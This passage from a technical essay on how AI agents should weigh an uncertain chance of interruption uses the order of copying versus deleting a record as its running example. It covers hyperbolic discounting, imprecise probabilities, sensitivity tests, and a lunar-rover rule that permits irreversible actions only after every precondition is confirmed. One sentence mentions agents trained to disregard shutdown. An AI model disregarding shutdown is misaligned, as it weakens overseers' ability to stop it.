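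Critics also worry that the argument would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping it is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the expected losses balance. They also balance for an agent choosing which of two log files to read first, because an unforeseen interruption leaves it without a report whichever it chooses. But in the record move, an unforeseen interruption does far more damage if the agent deletes first, so the losses don't balance.

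Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the engineer should have taken her one-in-a-million estimate at face value. The weighted average of that estimate and the corrected figure of 0.001 is about 1 in 9,900, which is still just above break-even.

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues think hardly anyone would claim to know it for the Large Hadron Collider, but software engineers can at least look at comparable systems. If the engineer sees a 1 per cent chance that their estimate is wrong, and the true rate in that case is like Anthropic's lowest figure of 0.5 per cent, the mean is about 1 in 20,000 and deleting first is right. If the rate is instead like Anthropic's highest figure of 5.8 per cent, the mean is about 1 in 1,700 and copying first is right.

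The mean of p is also not enough if the damage varies with p. Suppose a backup normally limits the interrupted value of deleting first to −100 points, but the backup fails under the same conditions that raise p to one in ten. The average interrupted value over the two cases is about −200. Combining that with the average p gives deleting first a value of 99.7 points, but its true expected value is still 89.9, because most interruptions happen when the backup has failed. The engineer has to calculate the value of each option in each case and then average the results.

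### An unknown hazard rate over many steps

For a job with many steps, by contrast, using the mean rate makes the agent look less reliable than it is. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and the hazard rate per step is either one in a million or one in ten, again with 99 and 1 per cent confidence. At the mean rate of about 0.001, the agent would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing. But the low rate has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and at that rate the agent almost always finishes, so its real chance of finishing is 98.9 per cent.

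A planner that is unsure of the failure rate should average the chances of finishing the job under each possible rate, not the rates themselves. An agent with the high rate fails within the first few dozen steps and can fail only once, but a calculation with the mean rate counts that danger at every step and so understates the chance of finishing. If the job is worth 100 points and the alternative is a certain 50, a planner that uses the mean rate will wrongly turn the job down. The two methods give the same answer for a single step.

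Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what this implies for the value of future rewards. A known constant hazard rate leads to the constant discount factor described earlier, known as exponential discounting. An uncertain rate does not. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, reproduce Sozou's result for an exponential prior, in which a hazard rate λ has probability density (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). The mean rate is k, and low rates are more likely than high ones. An agent with rate λ survives for time t with probability e^(−λt), so its average chance of survival is

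∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. Discounting rewards by 1/(1 + kt) is called hyperbolic discounting. The table compares four beliefs that all have a mean hazard rate of about 1 in 1,000 per step.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Survives 100 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
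| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 500 | 90.6% | 43.2% | 5.0% |
| Exponential prior | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 99% one in a million, 1% one in ten | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

Survival is evidence of a low hazard rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the rule for updating a family of priors that includes the exponential. With an exponential prior of mean k, the expected rate after surviving for time t is k/(1 + kt). An agent that starts with an expected rate of 1 in 1,000 per step and survives 1,000 steps should then expect a rate of 1 in 2,000.

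Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. Suppose an agent with the exponential prior can have 10 points after one step or 10.5 points after 100. It prefers the 10 points, because their discounted value is 9.99 and that of the 10.5 points is 9.55. If both rewards are 5,000 steps further away, it prefers the 10.5 points.

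The agent need not change its mind as the rewards get closer. Once it has survived the 5,000 steps, its expected hazard rate is only 1 in 6,000, and it still prefers the 10.5 points. But if it loses the record of how long it has been running, it will return to its original belief and take the 10 points. An agent that saves its working state should therefore save this record too.

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in a simulation called Pathworld. An agent chooses one of several paths, where path i takes i² steps and gives i points at the end. At the start of each episode, the simulation draws a hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. Paths 4 and 5 tie for best under Sozou's formula, at 2.22 points each. A planner that treated the mean rate as certain would choose path 3, which is worth 2.07.

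The agent with the correct prior estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. The error rose to 0.493 when the agent's k was double the true value and to 0.814 when it was half. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable even with an inaccurate prior. However, the best single discount factor had a smaller error than the agent whose k was too low. In Atari games, where the hazard was not uncertain in this way, acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference.

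These results hold only if the unknown rate stays the same throughout the job. If each step runs on a machine chosen at random from a large pool, the agent faces the mean rate at every step, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps drops back to 37 per cent.

### When no single probability is justified

An engineer may be unable to say how likely each rate is. Suppose she knows only that 1,000 runs have finished without an interruption, which puts the upper limit on p at 0.3 per cent. She could then treat p as lying anywhere between zero and that limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but that people have to use them anyway when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

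The agent could judge each option by its lowest expected value within the interval. Deleting first has an expected value between 69.7 and 100 points, and copying first between 98.7 and 99, so an agent using this worst-case rule would copy first. This seems sensible, since the agent gives up at most 1 point to avoid an expected loss of up to 29.

The same worst-case rule can be far too cautious. Suppose a job earns 100 points if the agent finishes it and −1,000 if it is interrupted, while doing nothing earns 0. The job is worth doing if the probability of interruption, p, is below 1 in 11. If the engineer can establish only that p is at most 10 per cent, the job's lowest expected value is −10 points, so the agent does nothing. Yet if p is really 1 per cent, the job's expected value is 89 points. With no evidence about p, the interval runs from 0 to 1. As long as finishing is better than being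 interrupted, the rule compares options only by their values if interrupted. A planner that leaves out interruption makes the opposite mistake and compares them only by their values if completed.

Under another rule, minimax regret, the agent picks the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice, is smallest. Refusing the job could lose 100 points and accepting it could lose 10, so the agent accepts. In the record move, the agent still copies first. But if p could be anything up to 1, accepting the job could lose 1,000 points, and the agent would refuse it. Both rules depend heavily on the upper end of the interval, which is the hardest part to establish.

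Rethink Priorities, by contrast, argues that an agent may sometimes round a small probability down to zero when the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish the two. Its paper compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres. Someone using it may be sure that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, if two probabilities are too close to distinguish on the evidence, the agent may treat them as equal, using 0.5 for 0.50001 and zero for 0.00001.

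A thousand runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of zero, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, so they don't justify letting the agent delete first. They support a wide interval, from zero to 0.3 per cent. Rethink Priorities mentions taking the midpoint as one way to choose a number from an interval. Here the midpoint would be 0.15 per cent, which is 15 times the break-even probability.

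Rethink Priorities thinks a case like this casts the most doubt on rounding down. Someone can build a missile to deflect an asteroid, and the chance that it works is between 0 and 1 in 900 million. The paper's answer draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that a person with a range of probabilities may act on any of them and may choose for practical reasons. Building a useless missile wastes money, while failing to build a useful one could be catastrophic, so there is good reason to act on a higher probability. In the record move, acting on zero could lose 29 points per move and acting on 0.003 could lose 1, so by the same reasoning the agent should not round down.

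Rethink Priorities finds rounding down easier to accept when unlikely events could favour either choice. For instance, a terrorist might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards the Earth. In the record move, an interruption after copying might leave two active records, so a customer pays twice. An engineer who counts only the faults she happens to think of may bias the comparison. She can avoid that bias by leaving out all the poorly understood faults, but this does not justify leaving out a well-understood one, such as the loss of the only copy.

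Imprecise evidence is harmless if every probability in the interval leads to the same choice. For the record move, the interval has to lie entirely below 1 in 10,001. Once the engineer has that much evidence, she can use the upper end of the interval and has no need to round down.

### What each justification requires

Some reasons for ignoring interruption require more knowledge of p than others. If two options would have the same value when interrupted and are equally likely to be interrupted, the interruption cancels out of the comparison, however large or small p is. An engineer can often judge from the design whether the probabilities are equal. Two orders of reading the same files on the same machine are about equally likely to be interrupted, even if nobody has measured how likely that is. But she has to consider whether an unknown fault would affect the options differently. A memory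 leak, for example, would be more likely to stop the longer of two jobs.

The break-even test requires an upper bound on the mean of p that accounts for any doubt about the model. A 95 per cent upper limit is not enough by itself, because it doesn't limit p in the other 5 per cent of cases. If the engineer has a 95 per cent limit of 1 in 20,000 and thinks the rate in the remaining cases could be 1 in 100, the mean could be as high as 1 in 1,800. To ignore interruption in order to save computation, the engineer also needs a bound on the damage.

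If an agent ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold, the engineer needs accurate estimates of probabilities near that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and the agent loses 1,000,000 points if it deletes first and is interrupted during a move. If the engineer estimates the probability of interruption at 1 in 9,000, the agent takes the risk into account and copies first. If she estimates it at 1 in 11,000, the agent ignores the risk and deletes first, and if that estimate is correct, it loses about 90 points per move on average. She would need about 2.7 million independent runs to distinguish the two rates with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

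If the threshold equals the agent's own failure rate, any error in measuring that rate produces the same proportional error in the threshold. Doubt about the rate makes this worse. An engineer who is certain that the failure rate is one in a million lets the agent ignore only risks below one in a million. If she comes to think there is a 1 per cent chance that the rate is about one in ten, and uses the mean, the threshold rises to about one in a thousand. Her reduced confidence in the agent now lets it ignore a 1-in-2,000 chance of deleting a customer's data.

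An agent built to disregard shutdown does not need an estimate of the shutdown rate, because its choices do not depend on that rate. Its builders still need to know whether their training produced such an agent, and they need an estimate of the crash rate if they want the agent to guard against crashes.

### How much an error matters

Some choices tolerate large errors in the failure rate. Young's formula sets the time between checkpoints at √(2CM), where C is the time a checkpoint takes and M is the mean time between failures. If the engineer's estimate of M is four times too high or too low, the interval is off by a factor of two. Saving checkpoints then takes half as much time as it should and redoing lost work takes twice as much, or the reverse. The two are equal at the best interval, so the total rises by a factor of

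(½ + 2) / 2 = 1.25.

In the earlier example, with a one-minute checkpoint and one failure a day, the overhead rises from about 3.7 to 4.7 per cent, which adds a little over two hours to a ten-day job.

A wrong estimate of p matters more in the record move, because the agent has to choose one order or the other. Suppose the engineer estimates p at 1 in 11,000 when it is really 1 in 9,000. The agent then deletes first, which loses an average of only 0.11 points per move compared with copying first. But over a million moves, it is interrupted about 111 times. If one interruption in ten comes between deleting and writing, the agent loses about 11 records, whereas copying first would have lost none. The average loss is also small only if the value assigned to a lost record is correct. If the company later decides that each one is worth −200,000 points instead of −100,000, the average loss rises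 to about 1.2 points per move.

Underestimating the failure rate p can lose the agent more points than overestimating it. If the engineer's estimate is just below break-even but the true rate is four times higher, the agent loses 3 points per move. If her estimate is just above break-even but the true rate is four times lower, it loses 0.75. However far she overestimates p, the agent can never lose more than 1 point per move by copying first. When the evidence is poor, she should therefore prefer an estimate that is too high.

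A simple sensitivity test is to repeat the calculation with p several times higher and lower. Among the three ways of moving a record (deleting first, copying first, and logging progress), copying first is best when p is between 1 in 10,001 and 1 in 26. If the engineer's estimate is 1 in 500, it can be wrong by a factor of almost 20 in either direction without changing the choice.

### A robot that acts without knowing its success rate

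An agent can also follow a rule whose safety does not depend on a failure rate. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a simulated rover that maintains a base on the Moon. The rover may take a reversible action, such as picking up a spare part, unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false. It may take an irreversible action, such as removing a module from a powered unit, only after confirming that every precondition is true.

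Huang and colleagues tested the rule in simulated missions with unreliable actions. At first, each action had an 84.7 per cent chance of producing all its intended effects, as they had measured on the simulated rover. They then halved the chance to 42.35 per cent. In 1,000 trials at each level, the median number of planning rounds rose from 4 to 16 and the maximum from 25 to 60. The rover completed every mission at the higher reliability and 991 at the lower. The other nine trials reached a limit of 80 actions.

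Huang and colleagues prove that, if its measurements are accurate, the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, however often its actions fail. In 5,000 trials with measurement error rates between 0.1 and 2 per cent, the rover took no hazardous action. It took one in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5 per cent error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10 per cent. The measured error rate was 0.72 per cent (40 wrong readings out of 5,537). An engineer can measure a rate of that size far more easily than a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

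For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that allowed irreversible actions unless the rover knew that a precondition was false. It led to hazardous actions in about 7 per cent of trials with accurate measurements. In roughly 70 per cent of all the hazardous trials under this rule, the rover had never checked the precondition that turned out to be false. The rule resembles rounding an unknown probability down to zero, because it lets the rover act without evidence that the precondition holds. In the runs where a language model did the planning, missions took a median of 991 seconds under the stricter rule and 801 under this one.

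The tests cover interruption only in part. The actions failed while the program controlling the rover kept running, and the simulated measurement errors were independent. If the program crashed halfway through an irreversible action, it could still do damage, even if all the preconditions were true. The rule still suggests how to handle an unknown p in the record move. Copying is reversible, so the agent can attempt it at any time, and it can delete the original once it has confirmed that the copy is complete.

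### When more testing is worthwhile

More testing is worthwhile only if the result might change the choice. The engineer from the earlier example thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that p is one in a million and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in ten. Without further evidence, her agent should copy first. If she knew for certain that p was one in a million, the agent could delete first and gain about 0.99 points per move. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth an average of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98 points per move. A test can be worth at most that amount times the number of moves the agent will make.

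Suppose she tests the agent on dummy records. If p is one in ten, an interruption will probably show up quickly. After 23 runs without an interruption, the mean of p falls just below break-even, and deleting first becomes the better choice, but only slightly. Planning a test of 23 runs is therefore worth less than 0.1 points per move on average, while a test of 50 runs is worth about 0.93. If each run takes 0.1 points' worth of machine time, the longer test takes 5 points, so it is worthwhile only if she has at least six moves to make.

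The engineer needs so few runs only because she considers just two possible rates and the high one is easy to detect. If she instead gave a 20 per cent chance to a rate of one in a thousand, she would need about 820 clean runs before deleting first became better. If she thought rates just above 1 in 10,001 were possible, she would again need roughly 30,000 runs for 95 per cent confidence.

She may not need a separate test, because the agent can collect evidence while copying first. Each move then loses at most 1 point compared with deleting first, and an interruption does not harm the record. If the two orders take about the same time and use the same services, the interruption rate when copying first is good evidence of the rate when deleting first, though it remains poor evidence about shutdowns.

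Reducing the damage can be more useful than measuring the risk. With the nightly backup described earlier, the break-even probability is 1 in 101. If the backup works even when p is high, the engineer's mean of one in a thousand is below this, so the agent can delete first. The backup then gains about 0.9 points per move, not counting the resources it uses. That is nearly as much as she would gain from knowing the true rate, and it requires no tests of p.
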